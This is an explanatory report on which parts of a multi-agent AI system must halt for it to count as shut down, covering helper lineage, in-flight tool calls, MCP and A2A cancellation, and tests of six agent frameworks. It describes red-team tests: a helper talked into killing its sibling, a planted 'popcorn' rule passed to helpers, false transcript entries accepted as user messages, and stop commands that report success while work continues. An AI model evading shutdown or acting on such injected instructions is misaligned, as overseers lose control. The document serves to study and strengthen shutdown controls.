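# Which parts of a composite AI system must halt for the system to count as shut down

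## What an orchestrated AI system consists of, and what "stopped" can mean

A composite AI system consists of cooperating parts, including language models, ordinary programs, other AI agents, outside services and sometimes people. Shutting one down raises the question of which parts must halt before the whole counts as stopped. That question hardly comes up for a single program on a single machine. Engineers, lawyers and safety researchers wrote about it in 2026 because AI products now routinely start work that continues without the program that started it.

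The older research on "the shutdown problem" mostly concerns a single agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defines it as the problem of designing agents that shut down on request in certain circumstances, do not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The difficulty is getting the agent to comply, and some formulations add that any helpers it creates must obey shutdown too. The definition does not specify what counts as compliance once the agent has delegated much of its work.

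### Agents, tools and helpers

An agent is an AI system that plans and acts toward a goal with little human direction. The companion report on agents to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. The central component is a language model, which only takes in and produces text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model outputs a request, and the email is sent only if a program with access to the account carries out the request.

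Such a request is a tool call. The program passes it to a tool, such as a payment service, a database or a command line, and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) describes this cycle as a loop of perception, reasoning and action, and also describes the files of notes that many agents keep between sessions. An agent with such notes can later resume roughly where it left off.

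A tool call is queued until the program sends it, and in flight from then until it finishes. While the call is in flight, it reaches a commit point, after which the part that requested the action can no longer withdraw it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, places this point where the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own, for instance when it hands an email off for delivery or when its request captures a payment. Earlier work, such as drafting the email, does not count as carrying out the action.

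An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and hands the pieces to helper agents (many sources call them "subagents"), which may start helpers of their own. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding-agent systems, names eight, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, in which a parent agent hands work to others. It concludes that the pattern emerged independently.

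Orchestrators differ in how much their records contain about their helpers. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) describes an orchestrator that starts two helpers. Each helper has its own context (the text its model works from), makes its own calls to the model, and returns only its final message. While a helper is working, the orchestrator's context therefore doesn't show what that helper has started. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which agents message their parents, children and siblings through queues, and a message waits until its recipient becomes active again. A background program owns all the sessions, which keep running after a user disconnects, and the system can recover an unloaded session from its saved state.

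### The ordering system at 14:00

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI purchasing system, "the ordering system", to keep its warehouse supplied. At 14:00 a manager orders it to stop. At that moment, its parts are in the following states.

| Part | State at 14:00 | What happens if nobody touches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator | Running | It starts more helpers and issues more calls |
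| Helper A | Running; the orchestrator started it to buy packaging | It goes on buying |
| Helper B | Running; helper A started it to deal with suppliers | It goes on dealing |
| Helper C | Running; it checks contracts for the ordering system and for another team | It finishes both teams' work |
| Tool call 1 | Done: an order for 400 cartons | The supplier ships the cartons |
| Tool calls 2 and 3 | In flight: helper B's deposit to a second supplier, helper A's change to the stock database | Either may take effect at any moment |
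| Tool calls 4 and 5 | Queued on a separate server: helper B's order for pallets, the orchestrator's email to a customer | They go out when their turn comes |
| The 02:00 job | Waiting in a scheduler on another machine | It restarts the orchestrator from its saved notes |
| Freight service | Another company's system, holding a truck booking | It charges for the booking at 18:00 |
| Warehouse clerk | Has a request to clear a loading bay | The clerk clears it |
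| Courier | Hired, and on the way to collect samples | The courier collects them and sends a bill |

The manager probably sees only the orchestrator, in a window with a stop button.

### Four things "stopped" can mean

The weakest meaning of "stopped" is that the central program has exited. The manager presses the button, and a second later the orchestrator's process is gone. This is easy to check, but *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that it shows only that one process ended, not whether that process's authority to act had already passed into remote tasks, credentials, queues or timed triggers. In the ordering system it had passed into nearly all of these. Helpers A and B may run on, the queue keeps emptying, and the 02:00 job restarts the orchestrator. An exit can even start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a program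 that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so killing the agent triggers the task.

Software sometimes reports a stop before the process has exited. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which the tester pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The result "aborted before completion" appeared immediately, but the command ran to the end and took effect. The process waited for it to finish, then exited with the success code. This happened in all three runs.

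A second meaning is that the system is idle, with no part computing. Computer scientists have long studied a precise version of this idea called termination detection, the problem of determining when every process is passive and no message is in transit. The condition on messages is needed because queues can be reported empty while work is still in transit. In an example from Zhu and Wang, one service truthfully reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another truthfully reports an empty incoming queue just before it accepts that message.

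Suppose that by 14:05 the manager has killed the orchestrator and all three helpers and cleared every message. Nothing in the company is now computing for the system, but the freight service will still charge at 18:00, because the booking is a record in another company's database, and the scheduler will still start the orchestrator at 02:00. Zhu and Wang make the general point that a timed trigger, a lasting credential or a prepared operation at an outside provider can still take effect when every process is passive.

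The manager presumably wanted quiescence, the condition in which no part can produce a further effect and no message that could cause one is in transit. Khan requires this of a cancelled run, meaning that no further effect of the run commits once the caller has observed the stop. Zhu and Wang define quiescence relative to one source of authority, so the withdrawn permission must have no remaining path to a new effect within the services the definition covers.

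Quiescence and idleness can each occur without the other. Helper C could work all afternoon for the other team while the ordering system was fully quiescent. To make the ordering system quiescent, the manager has to let calls 2 and 3 finish or fail and find out which, take calls 4 and 5 off the queue, delete the 02:00 job, cancel the booking or withdraw the permission to charge for it, and deal with the clerk and the courier.

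Finally, "stopped" can mean that past effects have been undone, with the cartons sent back and the stock database restored to its earlier values. Singapore AISI's report defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. It makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for halting and, where necessary, for reverting effects. Reversal matters because the manager may care much more about 400 unwanted cartons than about an email in a queue.

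Exit, idleness and quiescence all remove capacities from parts of the system, but undoing what the system did requires new actions, such as sending a cancellation, asking for a refund or booking a truck for the return. A quiescent system cannot take these actions, so a person or another program must. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes roughly this division for tool calls that nobody can cancel. It recommends that the software managing agents record compensating actions or a bounded repair plan when it terminates an agent, so that the effects do not go unmanaged.

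Undoing also depends on outsiders. The carton supplier may refuse the return, and a customer who has read an email cannot unread it. Lu warns that shutdown cannot necessarily undo a change to another organization's system, and Zhu and Wang leave rollback out of what they certify. Keeping rollback separate seems right, because no choice of which parts to halt would return the cartons. That choice matters only when "stopped" means quiescence.

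### Six places to halt a running system

Perez, a law professor, takes the perspective of whoever has to order the stop and lists six sites at which someone can halt a running agentic system. The table gives Perez's account of each, with the ordering system added in the last column.

| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt there leaves | In the ordering system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
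| The model's generation of new output | Model provider | Instructions already issued | Calls 2 to 5 go ahead |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer (the firm using the system) | A program that may retry, substitute a tool or take another route | Helper B may send its deposit another way |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The possibility of starting the program elsewhere | The 02:00 job does just that |
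| The servers running the model | Model provider | A running program with tool calls already issued | The queue keeps emptying |
| The processors underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation | The manager has no access to this site |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Effects elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs | The freight service charges at 18:00, and the record of the booking may be gone |

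Halting one site does not stop the whole system, because the other sites can keep running without it. If the deployer turns off the machine that runs the agent's program, the model still answers its other customers. Stopping the model leaves the program running, with requests already sent. Different firms usually control the program and the model, and Perez found that none of the forty laws and policies surveyed in the article provides for halting several sites at once. The list of sites is also incomplete. During an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through a shared repository of software components, which Perez counts as a further place to intervene.

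None of the six sites covers what Perez calls the blind spot of stop, the effects that the agent has already produced outside its own environment, such as messages sent and orders placed. These effects may be complete or still pending. The carton order is complete, so the only remedy is to undo it. The freight booking is pending, and for four hours after the stop order anyone with the right access can cancel it, probably with one phone call. It falls outside the six sites only because none of them is the freight company's own system. The clerk and the courier also fall outside them.

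A site is a place where a person can act. A boundary specifies which parts must be at rest afterwards, which a list of sites does not do.

### Too narrow and too wide

The boundary separates the parts that must halt for the system to count as stopped from everything else. A boundary criterion is a rule for deciding which side a given part falls on, such as "everything the orchestrator started" or "everything that acts on the company's authority". People can game a criterion by arranging the system so that it meets the rule while the work goes on. For example, a rule that covers only programs the orchestrator started would not cover a booking with an outside service.

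The boundary around the parts that must halt is too narrow if the work can still have effects after they have all halted, and too wide if it includes something that had no need to stop. Zhu and Wang show both errors in a single case. A remote worker serves two separate grants of authority, and work under the first has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. After the operator cancels the task, revokes the token that started it, and sees the local process exit, the remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real effect, so that boundary is too narrow. Removing everything downstream of the first grant, including the remote worker, is too wide because it also stops valid work under the second.

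Helper C, like the remote worker, is neither wholly inside nor wholly outside the system. It has to drop the ordering system's contracts and keep the other team's. Zhu and Wang add the condition that the shared part must not go on using the withdrawn permission under cover of the valid one. A boundary may therefore have to run through a component, separating two pieces of work that share one program.

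A large real-world example of the wide error comes from June 2026, though it concerned access to models and not a composite system. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, the company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the last restrictions on general access ended on July 1.

If the manager's boundary is too wide, the other team will call within minutes, but if it is too narrow, the first sign may be a freight charge at 18:00 or an orchestrator running again the next morning. It is hard to avoid both errors without knowing which parts belong to the stopped work. Lu observes that incomplete records of what each agent started or delegated make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks.

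## Helper agents: following the record of who started whom

The simplest boundary criterion counts everything the orchestrator started, directly or indirectly, as part of the system. In the ordering system, this includes helpers A and B. The rule is attractive because starting an agent is a distinct event that software can log as it happens. Whoever applies the rule later only has to read the log, without judging what a helper is for or what it may do next.

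A system's lineage is the log of which part started which. It gives the right boundary for shutdown if it is complete and the system's work stays with agents the system started. Current products can break both conditions.

### A tree of agents

Cai and colleagues model the lineage as a graph. Each agent is a point, the main agent (here the orchestrator) is a₀, and E is a set of arrows, where the arrow (a, b) means that a is the parent of b. When an agent creates a helper, the helper joins the graph together with the arrow that leads to it. Agent b is a descendant of a, written a ≺ b, if a chain of arrows leads from a to b. In these terms the criterion reads:

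inside = {a₀} ∪ {b : a₀ ≺ b}

In the ordering system, E contains (orchestrator, A) and (A, B), so the orchestrator, A and B are inside.

Cai and colleagues assume that every agent except the main one has exactly one parent. They reason that a session exists within one conversation window, such as a single WhatsApp chat, so a parent in another window cannot practically use it. They prove that the graph is a tree with the main agent at its root if this assumption holds and a chain of arrows leads from the main agent to every other agent.

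In a tree, each agent sits in exactly one branch, so the manager can halt helper A and everything beneath it without halting anything that another branch started. If an agent has two parents, the graph is no longer a tree, and the agents beneath one parent may also be beneath another.

This method fails for helper C, which both the ordering system and another team use. If the log allows only one parent, whether C counts as part of the ordering system depends on which of them happened to start it. If the orchestrator did, C is included in the shutdown, and the other team loses its contract checks at 14:00. If the other team did, C is left out and goes on checking the ordering system's contracts. Splitting C's work between the two requires knowing on whose authority C does each piece, which lineage does not record.

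The model also includes a rule about who may halt whom. Writing κ(a) for the set of permissions that agent a holds, the rule is:

Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) and ((a, b) ∈ E or a = a₀)

To halt another agent, an agent needs the "kill" permission and must be either the target's direct parent or the main agent. Explicit authorization for a particular agent can override this default. Cai and colleagues describe the rule in words more broadly than in their formula, allowing a direct parent to terminate any of its descendants. For example, if helper B had started a helper D, the formula would allow only B and the orchestrator to halt D. Under the description in words, helper A could too, because D is its descendant.

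The difference is harmless when the shutdown comes from the orchestrator, because the orchestrator may halt every agent on either reading. The difference matters more if the orchestrator has already exited. A may still halt B, but no agent in the system may halt A, so a person or program outside the system has to.

### What Cai and colleagues tested

Cai and colleagues tested whether real software follows the rule, mainly using version 3.13 of OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents. They had the main agent start two helpers. One held an open conversation and reported the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes. The other updated the price every ten seconds for an hour, so that it would still be busy during the test. The testers then told the reporting helper, in ordinary language, to terminate the other one. It found and terminated its sibling, although neither had started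 the other.

Cai and colleagues repeated their attacks with models from five other vendors (MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI). All five models were susceptible, so they blame the framework, not the model. The tests show that the attacks can succeed but don't measure how often. Two other frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, have no helpers that keep conversations open, so this failure cannot occur in them. Cai and colleagues attribute this to missing features, not better security design.

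They also found that a helper in OpenClaw may start with a copy of its parent's context, and that later changes to the parent's context do not reach that copy. If the manager types "stop buying" to an orchestrator built this way, helper A keeps working from its original instructions unless something passes the message down.

The copy can also contain more than the helper needs. The testers gave the main agent a standing rule to read out a file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". When they had it start a helper to tell jokes about history, the helper followed the rule too. I expect such a rule to remain in effect after the main agent stops, since the helper has its own copy.

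### Stopping a family of processes

On a single machine, the operating system already records a parent for every running process. A program can put a process and its children into a process group, so that one signal reaches all of them.

*Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation*, by the agent framework developer ConnectOnion, describes a test in which an operator approved a command that does nothing for 120 seconds and then pressed Stop. The browser showed the tool as interrupted, with an error code, but the command shell and its child process were still running. The framework had only stopped waiting for the result. Killing the shell alone would not have been enough, because a shell's child processes can keep running after it exits.

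The developers changed the tool so that it launches each hosted command in a new process session. To stop a command, the tool signals the whole process group to finish, then, after a short grace period, sends a signal that forces any remaining processes to end. Their new test launches a real child process, sends the stop, and checks that the process no longer exists. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* gives agents a stop command that also terminates a job's child processes.

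A process group can differ from a line of descent because a process can leave its parent's group. When a parent ends, the operating system assigns its surviving children to another process, usually init, the first process on the machine. After that, the operating system's record no longer shows who started them.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success and deleted the task from its table while the process kept running under init. Codex CLI stopped the right process by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and its task identifiers referred to the shell around the process. Each product behaved the same way in all five runs.

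According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, which covers later versions of Claude Code, when a user stops a task from the task list on macOS or Linux, or Claude Code stops it on exit, processes that had detached from the task's shell stop too. This does not contradict Li and colleagues, because they tested an earlier version and used the stop tool that the model calls.

### What each stop command reaches

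Many helper agents have no process of their own to signal. OpenClaw's helpers share one server process, and other platforms run each agent as a session on a remote machine. These platforms keep their own records, and a stop command uses the identifiers in those records.

OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* lists several stop commands that differ in what they stop. Stopping one run of a parent cancels the helpers belonging to that run, and their descendants. Typing /stop in the chat has a broader effect and also clears the session's queues. A plain abort that names no run leaves the helpers running, and they also continue if their parent finishes normally or times out. Stopping each helper by hand would be impractical in a large tree. By default, each session may have five active ordinary helpers and the tree may be five layers deep, so one orchestrator can have up to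 3,905 of them beneath it (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125).

Claude Code's default tree is smaller, with three layers and 20 helpers running at once, and Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a panel that displays it. Anthropic also documents a keyboard shortcut that kills all background helpers in the current session, but a user may have several sessions. According to Anthropic's *Agent view*, each background session is a full conversation that keeps running with no terminal attached. Claude Code also has an experimental feature for running teams of separate sessions under a lead session, and Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns of known limitations in how they shut down.

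AWS leaves its customers to record which agent started which. Its *Stop a running session* page describes an operation that ends only the session whose identifier the caller supplies, and advises developers to track active sessions in their own application. The sample code keeps a list of sessions and stops each one. It adds a session only after the call that invokes the agent has returned without an error, so a session that started before its call failed could be missing from the list. The operation also returns the same error for a session that has already ended and for one it cannot find, so that error does not prove that the session has stopped.

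| Command | What it halts | What it leaves running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw, stop on one parent run | That run, its helpers and their descendants, including queued ones | Unrelated runs, and commands that an agent deliberately started as independent |
| OpenClaw, /stop in the chat | The session's work, its queues and its tree of active helpers | Helpers whose owner the records do not settle |
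| OpenClaw, plain abort naming no run | Work in that chat | Every helper |
| Anthropic, Claude Code's kill shortcut | All background helpers in the session | The main conversation and other sessions |
| Anthropic, exiting Claude Code | The session's background tasks | Everything, if the user moves the session to the background instead of exiting |
| AWS, stop session | One named session | Every other session |
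| Docker, stop background job | One job and its child processes | Other jobs |

If the ordering system ran on OpenClaw, /stop at 14:00 would end helpers A and B, but a plain abort would stop the orchestrator and leave both helpers buying. On AWS, the company's own software would have to stop the sessions one by one, and it could stop B only if somebody had recorded B's identifier. None of these commands would reverse the deposit helper B has already sent.

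The tree can also grow during the stop. If the manager's software lists the descendants at 14:00:00 and helper A starts another helper a second later, the list misses the new one. The software should therefore block new starts before it makes the list. In OpenClaw, a successful cancellation does this for queued helpers, keeping them from starting while the running ones stop.

### Work that leaves the lineage

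Suppose helper A had finished at 13:55 and helper B was still dealing with suppliers. B is still a descendant of the orchestrator, but only through A. Cai and colleagues specify what happens to the arrows when an agent appears, but not when it ends. If the software deletes A and its arrows, a stop that follows the arrows down from the orchestrator will miss B. The definition therefore needs to keep ended agents in the graph for as long as any of their descendants might be running.

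Records also go missing for more ordinary reasons. Docker's *Background agents* warns that in remote sessions, the on-screen count of background agents may omit tasks that were running before the user connected or whose events were lost during recovery. It points users to a separate command for the authoritative list.

If OpenClaw is told to stop a helper whose owner it can't establish, it returns a result meaning that it found the helper but did not kill it, with an explanation. This errs toward stopping too little, but I think it's defensible as long as somebody reads the result, since OpenClaw could otherwise kill a different session that has taken over the same name.

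Work sent to an agent that already exists is a harder problem for the criterion, because starting an agent adds an arrow to the record but sending it a message does not. In Claude Code, an agent can resume a finished helper by sending it a message. In interactive sessions, if another helper sent the message, the resumed helper reports back to that one, so one agent started it and another now directs it. Where the user has enabled messaging between sessions, Claude can also message the user's other sessions, including some on other machines.

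Suppose the marketing department has run a translation agent for months, and at 13:50 helper B asks it to write to twelve suppliers. The agent is outside the boundary because nothing in the ordering system started it, and it keeps writing letters after A and B have halted. The criterion is therefore met while part of the work continues, even if nobody intended this.

Adding an arrow whenever one agent gives another a task, as well as when it starts one, would capture delegated work but make the boundary too wide. The translation agent would have two parents, so the graph would no longer be a tree, and halting everything beneath the orchestrator would also halt an agent with a day's work for marketing. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that sessions stay within their own windows, but that assumption is no longer justified when sessions can message each other. I don't see how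 lineage alone can include delegated work without also including agents that mostly do something else.

Because helpers can be resumed, the system needs a lasting record that they were halted. If the model stopped a Claude Code helper, a message from the model will start it again. If the user stopped it, Claude Code blocks the model's message, though the user can still restart the helper by writing to it. In OpenClaw, an explicit stop is final, but helpers interrupted by a server restart resume once the software has restored their operator's authority. If a manager reboots the server to stop the ordering system, helper B may well be running again a few minutes later.

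Finally, the system being stopped may be the one keeping the record. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts when running in the mode that bypasses permission checks. When the researchers added a false entry to a transcript and resumed the session, each of the three products in the study accepted the entry as a message from the user in all eight runs.

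They also checked whether a parent agent can tell who wrote a report. Claude Code and Gemini CLI altered or wrapped a helper's report so that a false sender label inside it could not pass for a real one. In Codex CLI, a false label was indistinguishable from a real one. A log with these properties may be accurate, but it cannot settle a dispute about what the system started.

Stopping a helper can also depend on the system being stopped. OpenAI advises Codex users to ask Codex directly to stop a running helper. This is convenient, but it relies on the main agent's model to understand the request and stop the right helper, and that model is the component a person is least likely to trust if something has gone wrong.

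### Outside records and limited lifetimes

One response is to keep the record of who started whom outside the agents' control. Li and colleagues call for a task identifier that covers a process and all its descendants, a check that a stop has worked, and an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent. They would also link each action to the input that caused it, which a record of who started whom doesn't show.

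Cai and colleagues propose a central registry. When a parent starts a helper, it registers the helper with permissions that nobody can change afterwards, and it cannot grant a permission it lacks. A program outside the model checks every action against the registry. If a helper tries to terminate a sibling, the program holds the request until their common parent confirms it. This should block the Bitcoin case, but the parent must be running to confirm the request, so a shutdown that halts the orchestrator first would leave such requests unconfirmed.

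*Quine* (2026) instead runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, so the operating system records which agent started which. An agent can renew itself with a cleared memory and still keep its process number and parent. However, the operating system's record covers only one machine and has the weakness with orphaned processes described above.

All three proposals make the record harder to lose or falsify, but they help much less with the translation agent. Even if an outside log included messages between agents, someone would still have to decide whether receiving a message makes an agent part of the ordering system.

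The other approach is to give every helper a limited lifetime, so that it ends unless someone renews it. This works even when the record is incomplete, because a forgotten helper eventually expires. A helper's remaining time also has to limit the lifetime of any helper it starts. Otherwise a helper with one minute left could start another with a fresh hour, and the work could go on indefinitely without any agent exceeding its limit.

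According to the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Agent coordination*, a helper has no time limit unless somebody sets one, and a parent's timeout does not stop its children. By default, OpenClaw stops counting an unfinished helper as active after two hours if it cannot verify what is running the helper. This limit applies only to the record, so in principle a helper could drop off the list while still working.

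A time limit short enough to stop helpers quickly also interrupts long jobs. With a 30-minute limit that somebody renewed at 13:59, a helper missing from the record could keep placing orders until 14:29. Limits on helpers don't affect the 02:00 job, because it is a scheduler entry with nothing running that could expire.

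## Tool calls already issued and jobs set for later

A record of which agent started which lists agents, so it may omit the 02:00 job and tool calls 2 to 5, which the agents have already sent. Quiescence still depends on the job and these calls, most of which have no process for the manager to kill.

### One call from proposal to result

Helper B's order for pallets, call 4, starts as a proposal. The model has written a supplier, a product and a quantity in a fixed format. Nothing outside helper B's program has changed yet, and the program can still discard the request.

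The program then puts the request in a queue on a separate server. Killing helper B no longer affects the request, but anyone with access to the queue can still stop the order from going out by deleting the entry.

That certainty ends when the queue server sends the request to the supplier. After that, the company can only send a second message asking the supplier's system to drop the request. The defense company Anduril makes this distinction in its software for assigning tasks. According to Anduril's *CancelTask*, a cancel command takes effect immediately if the software has not yet sent the task to an agent. Otherwise the software forwards the command to the agent, which must either end the task or report why it can't.

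The second message can also arrive too late. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for containing faults that spread between agents on several machines. In the main runs, about 1% of stop commands to the busiest machine took 2.3 seconds or longer. The system therefore treats a stop as useful only if it is expected to arrive before the effect it is meant to prevent.

Once the supplier's system accepts the request, it may return a task number and carry on working. The company then uses that number to refer to the order. If the manager kills helper B while it holds the only copy of the number in memory, the company may have no easy way to specify which task it wants cancelled.

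The supplier's system books the order at the commit point, so the last useful place for a check is just before that point. Zhan and colleagues put one there for devices under their system's control. The program that operates the device rechecks its permission at the moment of acting, while holding the lock that a stop command also needs. If the stop command gets the lock first, the program refuses the action. If the program gets the lock first, it records the action before passing it to the device.

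If a tool call returns a result after a stop, the program should write it to a log instead of feeding it to the model, because the result can prompt the model to start more work.

A call therefore belongs inside the boundary from the time it is proposed until someone knows how it ended. The manager can remove a call before dispatch, but afterward it can only request cancellation or wait. The ordering system has not stopped while call 2, helper B's deposit, might still go through.

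### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

Much of the traffic between agents and other software follows two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an AI application, the client, use tools on a server. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another, which may belong to a different company. Both include a message for cancelling work, but neither guarantees that the work will stop.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a server stop the work, free the resources and send no response when it receives a cancellation. The server may ignore the message if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. The client gets no confirmation either way.

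When a client using MCP's web connection disconnects, including because it was killed, the server must treat the disconnect as a request to cancel. A client connected to a local program through the program's input and output channels has to send an explicit cancellation message, which it cannot do once killed. When a call times out, the client should send a cancellation and stop waiting, so a "timed out" error doesn't show that the tool has stopped.

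A caller can also see a "cancelled" error for a request that the server still carries out. The documentation for Model Context Protocol's Ruby library describes how this can happen when a client sends a request and its cancellation over separate web connections. If the cancellation arrives first, the server may ignore it as referring to an unknown request, then carry out the request when it arrives. Under the July 2026 rules, the client cancels a request by closing that request's own response stream, which should avoid this race.

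Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* sets different rules for long jobs. The server alone decides when to answer a call with a task number instead of a result. To cancel a task, the client sends a request naming it. The server must acknowledge the request but need not stop the work, and the task may still finish normally. The client may delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. A client could therefore follow the protocol exactly and never learn whether helper B's deposit went out.

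Even a final status of "cancelled" shows only that the request didn't complete. A task that pays three suppliers could end as cancelled after paying one of them.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* similarly requires the receiving server to attempt cancellation but warns that it may not succeed, because the task may have finished or reached a stage that doesn't support it. Repeating the request does no harm. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, notes that cancelling a finished task returns a specific error, so the caller at least learns that the cancellation came too late. Google Cloud's *Method*, which documents the company's version of the A2A command, states only that the caller should expect no more updates about the task after a successful cancellation. The caller therefore can't tell whether the agent has stopped or has only stopped reporting.

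Leaving the outcome to the receiver makes sense because a supplier's system may be halfway through a payment, and only that system has the information to determine whether stopping would leave the accounts in a worse state than finishing. The standards could reasonably require a definite answer, though, and MCP's rule allowing a task's record to be deleted is unsuitable for a shutdown. The manager's software should keep every task number and check each task's status until it reaches a final state.

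### What the stop controls in six frameworks do

Much of the trouble starts in the framework, the library that runs an agent's steps, before a request reaches another company. Frameworks have controls that pause a run until a person approves an action, cancel the run or limit its time. Khan tested whether these controls prevent actions from taking effect.

Khan first set out four things that an operator would take the controls to guarantee, and calls them together a barrier contract:

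- While a run waits for approval, none of its effects that the controls cover takes place.
- An effect that the person rejects never takes place.
- When a run resumes, each effect takes place at most once.
- After the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run takes place.

No framework formally promises this. Khan infers the contract from the names of the controls, the documentation, practitioners' guides and an issue that one framework's maintainers filed themselves. A failure therefore means the software does less than operators have reason to expect, and some of the behavior may be deliberate.

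The six frameworks were LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. For each kind of failure, Khan wrote a minimal workflow that could show it. Khan used ordinary functions in place of a language model, so the results didn't depend on what a model proposed. Each tool wrote one line to a log at its commit point. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, and each test had a yes-or-no result. None of the six frameworks met every requirement of the contract.

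| Failure | Where it occurred | Where it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An effect takes place during an approval pause, so rejecting it comes too late | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI | CrewAI has no approval step before an action, only a review afterwards |
| An effect happens twice when the run resumes | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| An effect follows cancellation, with the tool on a separate thread | LangGraph, LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrewAI | Does not apply to LangGraph.js |
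| An effect follows cancellation, with an asynchronous tool | LangGraph.js | LangGraph, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| An effect follows a reported timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI |
| The framework reports the timeout only after the effect has taken place | CrewAI | |

Whether cancellation stopped a tool depended on how the tool ran, which an operator would never see. In three of the Python frameworks, the same tool stopped cleanly when it ran as an asynchronous function, which can be interrupted while it waits, but kept going when it ran on a separate thread. OpenAI's framework avoided one such problem by not allowing its own time limit on a tool that the limit couldn't stop.

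Khan ranks the approval failure as the most serious. It happens because frameworks run independent branches of a workflow at the same time. If one branch pauses to ask a person for approval, the others continue and can send an email or make a payment before the person answers.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, one approval request and one to three effects. LangGraph works in rounds, running every step that is ready and starting the next round when all of them have finished. All 577 effects in the same round as the approval request took place during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval request on its own branch. A pause in LangGraph therefore prevents the next round from starting but lets the current one finish.

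How much this matters in practice depends on how often models propose several actions at once. Khan ran four live models through LangGraph, 300 times each, on three tasks that tend to produce such plans. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. These were all the runs in which the model proposed a plan of the dangerous form, so the framework never held the action back. GPT-4o gave similar results in LlamaIndex (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

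Khan chose tasks likely to cause the problem, so the rate of 215 in 1,200 does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. In a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and then took actions one at a time. None of the 71 batches containing an action that needed approval also contained a harmless lookup, but GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as publishing a release and announcing it, the model issued both at once in all 500 runs.

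An approval pause is also not a shutdown. The results closest to the manager's order at 14:00 concern cancellation, where Khan expects the likely damage to be one effect from a call already in progress. In the ordering system this would be call 3, Helper A's change to the stock database, which could take effect a second after the screen reports that the run has been cancelled. Khan also searched public bug trackers and found thirteen direct reports of these failures, including one of a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to the end after its user had cancelled it.

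A common suggestion is to use a durable-execution engine, which records every step of a workflow so that another machine can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used engine. Temporal prevented repeated effects, because a step that had already finished returned its recorded result instead of running again. But an effect in a parallel branch still took place while the workflow was waiting for approval, and a tool that had passed its deadline still completed its action. Khan doesn't count these as violations of Temporal's guarantees, because its documentation never implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

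In Temporal, a running tool can receive a cancellation only through heartbeats, the regular signals it sends to show that it is still working. A tool that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and did nothing further, but the same tool without heartbeats carried out its action even after the run had appeared as cancelled to the caller.

### A gate in front of every effect

Khan argues that the approval failure follows from the structure of these frameworks. When an approval request pauses only one of several parallel branches, there are three possibilities: the other branches wait, which loses the speed of running in parallel; their effects take place during the pause; or something outside the step's own schedule checks each effect before it happens. A framework could include such a check, but Khan built it as a separate program, SoundGate, so that it would work with all six frameworks.

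A tool must submit each effect to the gate before carrying it out. The submission gives the run it belongs to, a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this key for this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
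4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

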